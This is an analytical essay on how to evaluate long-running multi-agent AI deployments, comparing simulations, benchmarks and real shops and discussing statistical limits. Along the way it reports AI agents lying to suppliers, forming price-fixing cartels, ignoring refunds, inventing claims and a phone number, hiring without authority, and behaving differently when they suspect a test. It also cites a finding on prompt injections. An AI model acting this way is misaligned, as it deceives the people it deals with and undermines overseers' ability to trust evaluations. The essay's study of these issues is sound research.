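Moltbook users had reasons to cheat, such as gaining attention, promoting cryptocurrencies or taking control of other people's agents. Li cites a finding by Simula Research Laboratory that 2.6% of content contained prompt injections, which are texts designed to make any agent that reads them follow the writer's instructions. A successful injection benefits the attacker at another owner's expense, so using one is defection. But the finding does not show that any agent chose to cheat, because a person may have written the text or told an agent to post it.

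Some agents did meet each other again. *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,434 posts from the site's first twelve days. When commenters asked the original poster for a reply, the two were more likely to reply to each other repeatedly. The sample included only posts with 5 to 150 comments, where such exchanges are easiest to find. One owner whom Lai and colleagues interviewed also noticed "the same names throughout the threads".

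But most contact was brief and one-sided. Li found that about 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and that people return one another's comments 23 times as often as the agents did. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* reports that no agent stayed influential for long and that the society had no shared memory. An agent that cheated another would therefore have had little reason to expect retaliation.

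Owners could also escape a bad reputation by abandoning an agent that others distrusted and using another account. Li reports that when the security company Wiz examined Moltbook's exposed database, it found only about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, so two agents that seemed to be strangers could have the same owner. At one point, four accounts were producing 32% of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5% after the people running the site intervened, a remedy that did not depend on agents remembering who had spammed them.

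## Which findings needed a long run?

Most studies of Moltbook covered only its first few weeks, and some of the best-known episodes in the longer deployments took minutes. A months-long run can produce findings that a one-hour test would have produced for much less money. It helps to sort findings by how long the deployment ran before the behaviour appeared and whether a short sandbox test could have produced it.

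### Why a late appearance is not enough

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a certain mistake in any hour, whatever happened before. In one long run, the mistake would take 100 hours to appear on average, so it may look like something that develops slowly. But a hundred separate one-hour tests would have the same 63% chance of catching it as one 100-hour run. Researchers need the long run only if the chance depends on something that builds up, such as the agent's notes or its customers' boredom.

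Researchers can sometimes study the effects of what builds up over a long run without repeating the run. AI Digest publishes the memory files of the Village's agents, so someone could load a file that took six months to create into a new agent and watch the agent for an hour to see what the file does.

In the table, "not recorded" means that the published accounts do not give the running time before the behaviour began. The last column is mostly a judgement, since few people have tried to reproduce these episodes.

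| Finding | Time before it appeared | Could a short sandbox have produced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Village agents turn a scavenger hunt into a global project | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Project Sid's agents take on different roles | Within 20 minutes | Yes, and one did |
| Claude agents start inventing claims in promotional emails | 5 to 10 emails | Yes, with a simulated inbox |
| Grok agents fight and steal in Emergence World | Within the first day | Yes |
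| o3's imaginary contact list misleads the other agents | Not recorded; the search then took 4 days | Yes for the false belief, probably for the search |
| Heifer's polite refusal becomes a claim of global use | Not recorded; during one email campaign | Probably |
| Claudius brings back discount codes it had promised to end | Days; running time not recorded | Probably, with simulated customers |
| Luna stops applying its attendance policy | Not recorded; noticed after months | Probably, with simulated shifts |
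| Gemini 3.1 Pro turns a note about saving time into a warning | Not recorded | Yes, starting from the saved memory file |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro learns to blame software for its misclicks | Not recorded | Perhaps, starting from its accumulated notes |
| OpenLife's agents become easier to tell apart | About six weeks; running time not recorded | Unknown |
| Anthropic's staff tire of pressing Claudius for deals | Months | No |
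| Fewer people get excited about an AI fundraiser | Up to a year | No |

Some behaviours, such as the roles in Project Sid, appear early but need a long run to show that they last. The publishing partnership between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 lasted four months, which a shorter run could not have shown.

The growth of claims over a campaign probably depended more on the number of emails than on the number of days. Heifer's two refusals came from real people, but a researcher could write similar replies and have a group of agents work through a simulated inbox in an afternoon.

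Luna's forgotten policy might have shown up in a short run, even though months passed before anyone dealt with it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) presents the episode as an example of agents' difficulty in acting without a direct prompt. If that was the cause, Luna might have ignored the policy the first time the employee was late. A simulation could also run through the employee's 23 shifts very quickly.

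The behaviours most likely to have needed a long history are Gemini 2.5 Pro's habit of blaming software and the growing differences between OpenLife's agents. Both could plausibly come from agents rereading their own notes, though nobody has confirmed this.

The clearest cases are findings about people. Anthropic's employees got bored with Claudius only after months with it, and simulated customers would not have got bored unless someone had programmed them to.

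### When does a team beat one agent?

Short experiments are better than the long deployments at showing whether a team does more than a single agent could. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, or standard sets of scored tasks. The study covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, and gave teams and single agents the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

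In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system combined their answers. In a centralized team, one agent coordinated the others. In a decentralized team, the agents talked directly to one another. A hybrid team had a coordinator, but its agents also talked directly to one another.

The most reliable predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. An earlier version of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), found that adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent got more than 45% of the tasks right. Kim and colleagues checked this threshold on programming and command-line tasks, where it correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of the configurations. They describe it as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law.

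The kind of task mattered too. Centralized teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which agents can divide into parts. In a planning game where each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. These are relative changes, so if a single agent succeeded 30% of the time, an 80.8% improvement would raise that rate to 54%, and a 70% decline would lower it to 9%.

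Kim and colleagues attribute the losses partly to the fixed budget. Each agent in a team has fewer tokens and has to compress what it knows into messages that lose some detail. Teams also multiplied errors, by a factor of 17.2 when the agents worked independently and 4.4 when a coordinator checked results before combining them.

The AI Village fits this pattern fairly well. Its agents benefited from sharing information when searching for an easy computer game, and Kim and colleagues' decentralized teams did 9.2% better than single agents at searching the web. But Tekofsky found that on longer projects, single agents typically did about as well as the whole Village. That is a poor result for the group, because the Village's agents did not have to split one agent's budget, as the teams in Kim and colleagues' experiment did.

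The experiment also helps explain why Seymour Cash was a weak manager. A coordinator reduces errors by catching them, and Cash rarely turned Claudius down.

Other short tests are even less favourable to teams. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability" when two of them share the work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in a game where agents were told to help and had nothing to gain by withholding help. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. The temptation to cheat therefore can't be the only reason that groups of agents fail.

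But the 45% threshold is hard to apply to the Village's goals, because an agent told to raise as much money as possible has no success rate, unlike one that either fixes a programming bug or doesn't. Kim and colleagues' benchmarks also cannot show whether agents remember who misled them last month, because each attempt ends when the task does.

### Turning the need for coordination up and down

ALEM, a benchmark from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the simulated worlds. Three agents explore, gather materials, trade, build and fight in a survival game. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target simultaneously. In others, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a set time.

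A single number, α, between 0 and 1, sets the difficulty. Raising α makes more tasks require the whole team, shortens the time for handovers, and makes specialization matter more. The map and the opportunities for joint work stay the same. A specialist always succeeds at its own kind of task, while any other agent succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is 70% on Easy (α = 0.3) and 10% on Hard (α = 0.9).

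The table shows some of the results on Hard, as percentages of the maximum reward. Each column has its own maximum, so the total is not the sum of the other columns.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Agents trained on ALEM for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
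| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

GPT-5.4 was good at ordinary tasks but poor at coordination, so individual ability did not ensure good teamwork. The human team scored 22.1% after 455 of a possible 10,000 steps, when its two hours ran out. Its lead came mostly from ordinary tasks, and one session is too little to show that people coordinate better than Gemini.

The language models averaged about 6% on Easy, Medium and Hard alike. They coordinated so unreliably that making coordination harder barely affected the average. They had particular trouble acting at the same moment, which required them to agree on a target, get into position and choose the right step. Gemini earned 18% of the available reward on the strictest tasks of this kind, and the next-best models earned 9%. The models did even worse at building things together, where Gemini earned 7% of the reward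 and no other language model earned more than 2%.

Messages helped more than anything else the researchers tested. When they stopped Gemini's agents from communicating, the coordination score on Hard fell from 17.5% to 5.3%. Taking away the agents' private notes instead lowered it to 13.1%, but Gemma's score barely changed without notes, going from 8.8% to 8.6%. Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan more than twice as often as Gemma's, which mostly recorded facts that the next prompt would repeat. The Village had the same problem on a larger scale, with archives that went unread.

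Messages did more harm in the Village than in ALEM, as with o3's contact list. ALEM's agents also have to trust one another to some extent, but they soon see in the game whether a teammate has turned up at the right place.

Tessera and colleagues also tested six teams of mixed models. All six coordinated worse than teams of identical copies of the same models, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, although five did better at ordinary tasks. If this holds more widely, the Village's mix of models makes coordination harder. But Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. Identical agents may be better at coordinating but worse at catching one another's mistakes, and ALEM tests only coordination.

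An ALEM game can last 10,000 steps, or 250 of the Village's 40-action memory cycles. But the scaffold repeats the rules at every step, so an agent cannot lose track of one as Luna did. ALEM can test long plans, but nothing carries over between games, so it cannot test how agents treat a partner who let them down in an earlier game. Tessera and colleagues did not test any Claude models, which ran most of the shops and much of the Village.

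### A simulated year of business

A third approach, used by Andon Labs, is to simulate the passing of time. In the original test, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), models running a simulated vending machine misread delivery schedules and forgot orders, much as Mona and Vendo later did in real businesses. By August 2025, the company had also installed seven real machines in offices, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. It used what it learned from them to make the simulation messier.

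Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and stocks the machine. Suppliers may cheat it or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers sometimes demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

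A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would need about 7 to 12 days to produce them, and several runs can happen at once. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The company ran six, for a total of about $624, which is less than AI Digest was spending on the Village every two days in June 2026.

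A model can start deceiving suppliers within the first week of a simulated business. On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. On day 200 of another, it multiplied its real past prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as what a former supplier had charged. Andon Labs chose these examples to illustrate the lying, so there may have been earlier cases in its runs.

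Repeated runs can also show how common a behaviour is. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

### How the simulation compares with real shops

Models do much better in the simulation than they have done in most real businesses.

| Business | Model | Length | Starting money | Result |
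|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated year | $500 | $15,515 on average |
| Vending-Bench 2 | GPT-5.5 | Simulated year | $500 | $7,524 on average |
| Anthropic's shop, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Months | Not reported | Steady weekly profits from October 2025 |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April to mid-September 2026 | $100,000 | About $60,000 left |
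| Stockholm café | Gemini, then GPT-5.5 | April to June 2026 | About $28,000 | About $1,700 left |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Three leading models | 77 hours | $1,000 for each of 15 businesses | All 15 lost money |

The Vending-Bench simulation is closest to Anthropic's shop, which also eventually made money. The store and the café lost money, but they had to pay rent and wages, so their losses don't contradict the simulation's results for vending machines. A good score is still weak evidence that a model could run a different kind of business. GPT-5.5, for example, made a healthy profit in the simulation but made basic mistakes in the café.

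Simulated customers are also much simpler than real ones. Their purchases depend on the price, season, weather and day of the week, and they don't ask for tungsten cubes or forge board decisions. Futurism reports that when Wall Street Journal reporters tested a real machine that started with $1,000, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Vending-Bench has dishonest suppliers, but no group of customers trying to get free goods, as the reporters did.

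Vending-Bench also doesn't simulate staff. Schäfer found in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that Andon Market's employees were satisfied, but Vending-Bench would not count their satisfaction because it scores only the bank balance.

In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing machines in the same place, Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in one run, Opus 5 decided to ignore refund emails because it saw no clear penalty. In a real office, customers could complain to the owner or warn their colleagues. The agents also know the business will be judged after exactly one year, so they have less reason to protect their reputations near the end.

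Some models recognize that the business is simulated. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and remembered details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, Fable suspected a trap. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Its caution may have come from recognizing the test, in which case its score is a poor guide to how it would run a real vending machine. But some of its suspicions were reasonable, because the simulation does include dishonest suppliers.

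In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start businesses with real money and no simulated customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, without human help. The 15 businesses made only 12 sales in total. Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent so little. Claude made 11 of the sales but lost an average of $203.

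The pace of this test again depended on real customers, and three days is very little time for a new business to find them. The test was also too short for the ranking to mean much, since an agent that did nothing and kept its $1,000 would have beaten all 15.

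## What do these runs leave uncontrolled?

Most of the longer deployments have had fewer copies than Andon Labs' three-day test, which gave each model five businesses. There is only one AI Village, one Andon Market and one community of 936 research agents. The people running these projects also changed them along the way, helped when agents got stuck, and wrote most of the accounts of what happened. The events were real, but it is hard to tell how typical they were or what caused them.

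### One run, one history

The Village has only one copy of most models, so a model's habits are hard to tell apart from the effects of that copy's history. Tekofsky warns that a fresh run might turn out completely differently.

Having only one run also limits what a success can show. Suppose a deployment ends without a collapse, meaning that its agents never die out or stop working for good. Let p be the chance that any one run collapses. The chance of seeing no collapse in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a lucky streak would happen only one time in twenty:

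(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless.

| Independent runs, none of which collapsed | 95% upper bound on the chance of collapse |
|---|---|
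| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

One run without a collapse is weak evidence that collapses are rare. *TerraLingua* ran each version of its world five times. Even if all five runs avoid collapse, the true collapse rate could still be nearly half, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 5% takes 59 runs, all without a collapse. The Village cost about $10,000 a month in June 2026, so 59 month-long copies of it would cost about $590,000.

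Counting months instead of runs doesn't solve this. By early November 2026, the Village had been running for 19 months. If each month were an independent trial, the bound would be about 15% per month. But the agents carried their memories from one month to the next, and staff restarted idle agents and removed disruptive ones. Without those interventions, some of the calm months might not have been calm.

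### Why 27 agents do not count as 27

Adding agents to a world is no substitute for running more worlds. The Village's agents read the same messages and use the same tools, so they tend to go right or wrong together. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If n observations each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

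The average of m independent observations has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how often agents check a teammate's claim before repeating it, and the correlation between agents (ρ) is 0.5. The Village's 27 agents are then equivalent to about 1.9 independent agents (27/14). Doubling the Village to 54 agents would raise this only to 1.96, and no number of agents could raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2.

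The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. Nobody has measured it in the Village, and it would differ from one behaviour to another. If it were 0.1, the 27 agents would count as 7.5 independent agents.

Measurements from other settings suggest that 0.5 is plausible. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

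Kohli's models never talked to one another. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) let copies of one model discuss difficult arithmetic problems. Agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78, where 1 is complete agreement. By their measure of diversity, thirty agents ended up with about 1.8 different answers, compared with about 6 when they revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The agreement scale also counts agreement on correct answers, so the 0.78 isn't directly comparable with Kohli's 0.39.

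Kozobarich describes a case from the *Agents of Chaos* experiment in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them. The agents treated their agreement as extra confirmation, but it added no evidence because both had relied on the same sign of the sender's identity, which an attacker might have compromised.

A researcher who studies only one world can mistake an effect of its history for a trait of the models. If something in the Village's history made all its agents more trusting, the models themselves would seem trusting, and the researcher would need a second Village to tell the difference.

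### Changes in the middle of a run

Changing a deployment while it runs is sensible if the goal is a better shop, but it makes the results harder to interpret. For example, a fall in false emails after AI Digest's ban on unsolicited messages could mean that the Village's agents had become more honest, or only that they were sending fewer emails.

Anthropic's profit chart for Project Vend combines all the shop's locations, so total profit could have risen because Anthropic opened more machines, even if the shopkeeper's decisions were no better.

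The world around the agents would change even if the people in charge changed nothing. Tekofsky notes that nobody can repeat the first fundraiser run by AI agents, because it has already happened.

### Help that disappears from the record

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recorded the human help an agent received when they asked it to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. People stepped in five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a software crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of where its login details were. Readers can use this record to judge how much the agent did alone.

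This is much harder to do for the Village. Viewers advised the agents during the early months, and staff have continued to steer them, yet the table in Kapoor and colleagues' survey of ten earlier experiments describes the human role as "setup-only". Help is easy to leave out of a short summary, even when someone familiar with the project, in this case Tekofsky, is a co-author.

When an agent gets help after a failure, observers also can't see how the failure would have ended without it. For example, automatic nudges sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 back to work, so nobody could find out whether it would have restarted by itself an hour later or stayed idle for a week.

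### Agents that suspect a test

In early 2025, some of the Village's agents mistook themselves for humans and planned to attend events in person. By the end of the year, according to Tekofsky, they more often assumed they were in training or being evaluated. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro described the date as "December 31st, 2025 in this simulation", although it was using a real computer connected to the internet.

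An agent that thinks charities are fictional may care less about sending them false claims, while one that expects a grade may be more careful. No one has published a measurement of either effect in the Village.

Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, partly because capable models increasingly work this out anyway. They argue that this awareness is mainly a problem for tests of alignment, where a model may behave better because someone is watching. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, whether or not it believed it was being evaluated.

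That seems right for abilities, but not for cooperation, which depends on what an agent does when it could gain by doing something else. If an agent leaves a neighbour's credits alone because it suspects a researcher is watching, its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do unobserved.

The app experiment contains a possible example of the problem. When the agent reached the phone number field on Apple's form, it made up a number instead of asking for one. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they think this may have encouraged it to make up the number.

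### Would one agent have done as well?

Few of the long deployments include a single agent working on the same task for comparison. Without one, a group's improvement can be misleading, as Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment shows. Agents often gave better answers after a debate, but most of the benefit apparently came from reconsidering their answers rather than from learning from one another. The researchers had some agents reconsider their own earlier answers and showed others answers to unrelated questions. Reconsidering alone improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and the results of debate and reconsidering differed by no more than three points.

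Some of the best evidence for teamwork in the Village comes from autumn 2026, when other agents found defects that Claude Opus 5 had missed in its mathematical programs. But no one has published a comparison with Opus 5 spending the same time rereading those programs itself. The reviewers may well have had an advantage, since some ran on other companies' models. Mixing different models was the only change Bertalanič and Fortuna tested that made a team's answers substantially less redundant.

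### Which stories reach readers

The Village produces so much material that anyone writing about it has to leave out almost all of it, and writers pick the episodes that are funny or make a point. Readers learn about the imaginary contact list but not about the hundreds of sessions in which an agent opened the right file and edited it.

Searching the whole record lets researchers estimate how often a behaviour occurs, which an anecdote can't do. AI Digest looked for cases where agents said they would make something up and then did so, and found about one in every 1,700 summaries of their reasoning. This figure understates how often agents invented things, because it misses cases like the Heifer emails, where they expressed no such intention.

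A similar selection affects which deployments become public. In *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web*, Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026), a person and an AI agent who publish a newsletter together, searched for operations in which an agent had a continuing job, made decisions with consequences and left a record that outsiders could inspect. They found only a handful, including the Village and Andon Market. They suspect many more exist inside companies, which have little reason to publish their failures and tend to stop noticing automation that works, so it is unclear whether the public cases make agents look better or worse than they usually are.

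One of the projects they list, the online station MUGEN Radio, started with 20 euros and says it will close if the money runs out. If ten stations like this opened and nine went broke, someone searching a year later might find only the survivor and conclude that agents are good at running radio stations.

Many of these accounts also come from the people who ran the project. Kapoor and colleagues found that this is common and that there is little independent verification. Publishing logs, as the Village does, partly addresses this because outsiders can check the official account against them or find episodes it missed. Developers can also hand the system to someone else, as Anthropic did with The Wall Street Journal.

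### The case for running them anyway

AI Digest is open about most of these limits. Tekofsky describes the Village's events as existence proofs and compares the project to doing anthropology while living in a real village. An anthropologist who spends a year in one village cannot say how common its customs are elsewhere, but may notice customs that survey writers didn't know to ask about.

Kapoor and colleagues extend this into a general argument for what they call open-world evaluations, which are long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, that researchers run only a few times and assess by reading the logs. They argue that benchmarks can make agents look better than they are, because developers can train a model for any task that is specified precisely enough to score automatically. Benchmarks can also make agents look worse, for instance when a CAPTCHA stops an agent that could have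 done the rest of the task. A person can help the agent past the CAPTCHA in a single run, but can't do so across hundreds of runs.

A score also records only what the designer decided to count. The agent in the app experiment got its app published, so a pass-or-fail test would have marked it as a success and missed the phone number the agent made up. The test would also have missed a useful change the agent made without being asked. While waiting for Apple's decision, it found a cheaper way to check for it and cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3.

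Project Vend also produced surprises like this. When an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying, Claudius tried to recruit the employee as a security officer. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. A benchmark designer probably wouldn't have thought to test for this, but someone could now write a short test of how agents respond to reports of theft and run it a hundred times.

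The best argument for long deployments is probably that they can discover behaviours that researchers then measure in cheaper tests. They can also give early warning of a new ability, because a single success shows that agents can do something. The app experiment cost about $1,000, so repeating it hundreds of times to find the success rate would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and by then the model would be out of date.

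The argument is weaker for questions about how well agents cooperate. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, and that one success may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. The table shows how these limits apply to claims about groups of agents.

| Type of claim | Can one well-documented run support it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something can happen | Yes | A false claim by one agent can occupy a whole group for days |
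| Something always happens | No, but one run can disprove it | Agents always accept correction from people |
| How a particular event unfolded | Often, if the logs are complete | The contact list spread from o3's message into other agents' memory files |
| How often something happens | No | One team in three would search for a list that doesn't exist |
| One change caused another | Rarely | Seymour Cash made the shop more profitable |
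| One model cooperates more than another | No | Claude agents are more honest teammates than Gemini agents |
| Something will not happen | No | A group of Claude agents will not collapse |

### A better test of a manager

A real deployment could answer some of the causal questions. Project Vend had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, so Anthropic could have introduced a manager like Seymour Cash in each city on a different date to test whether it helps.

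Each city would start with its own copy of the shopkeeping agent, and the copies would keep separate notes. Otherwise, a rule that the manager set in London could reach New York before New York had a manager. Anthropic would choose the order of the cities at random. It would keep the model, tools and prompts the same throughout, and make any unavoidable change in all three cities on the same day.

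| City, in random order | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No manager | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| Second | No manager | No manager | Manager | Manager |
| Third | No manager | No manager | No manager | Manager |

Medical researchers call this a stepped wedge trial. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, explain that it lets researchers compare a site's results before and after the change, and also compare sites with and without the change at the same time. The second comparison matters because results may be improving everywhere for some other reason.

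Suppose weekly profit in the first city rises by $70 after the manager arrives. Over the same weeks, it rises by $50 in the two cities that don't have a manager yet, perhaps because customers everywhere have grown tired of haggling. A before-and-after comparison would credit the manager with $70, but the better estimate is $20. The last six weeks add little because by then no city is left without a manager for comparison.

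Anthropic could instead switch the manager on and off in each city. But the shopkeeper would still have notes from its time with the manager, so the weeks without one would no longer show how it behaves alone.

Anthropic also needs to choose the main outcome before the trial starts. Cash cut discounts but tripled refunds, so choosing the measure afterwards could make Cash look like a success or a failure. A sensible choice would be weekly profit after refunds, store credits and the cost of the manager's own tokens. If Anthropic instead looked at ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one "effect" even if the manager had none.

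This design would estimate the average effect of adding this particular manager to these shops, separately from changes that affected all three cities equally. It would not rule out a local coincidence, such as London's staff losing interest in the week their manager arrived. It also would not show why the manager helped or hurt.

With only three cities, even the basic result would be uncertain. Because the order is random, the researchers can test the result by calculating the manager's apparent effect for the order they used, then recalculating it from the same data as if they had used each of the other orders. The p-value is the share of all possible orders, including the one used, that give an effect at least as large as the real one. Three cities have only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so the p-value can never be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17, however good the manager is.

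Anthropic could improve on this by also choosing each starting week at random from two candidates. That would give 6 × 2³ = 48 possible schedules, so the lowest possible p-value would be about 0.02. *Power of a randomization test* (Bouwmeester and Jongerling, 2020) points out that a study with fewer than 20 possible schedules cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

But three cities would still often miss a real effect. In Bouwmeester and Jongerling's simulations, a study needed about six participants for an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, one as big as the normal variation between measurements. Gradual effects were even harder to detect. In one simulated study with six participants, the chance of detection fell from 97% to 40% when the effect built up over the first quarter of the treatment period instead of appearing at once. A manager that needed a few weeks to learn the business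 would create the same difficulty.

Barker, D’Este and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods*, simulated trials with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a sale lost money. With only three sites, no standard method of analysis both gave an unbiased estimate and kept false alarms to 5%. Barker and colleagues recommend switching at least two sites at each step.

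For Project Vend, that would mean six shops, with two getting a manager on each date. The dates could be assigned in 90 ways, which would allow a p-value as low as 0.01. Six shops would still be far too few to study rare disasters. Even if none of them had one during the trial, the upper bound on each shop's chance of a disaster would be 39%.
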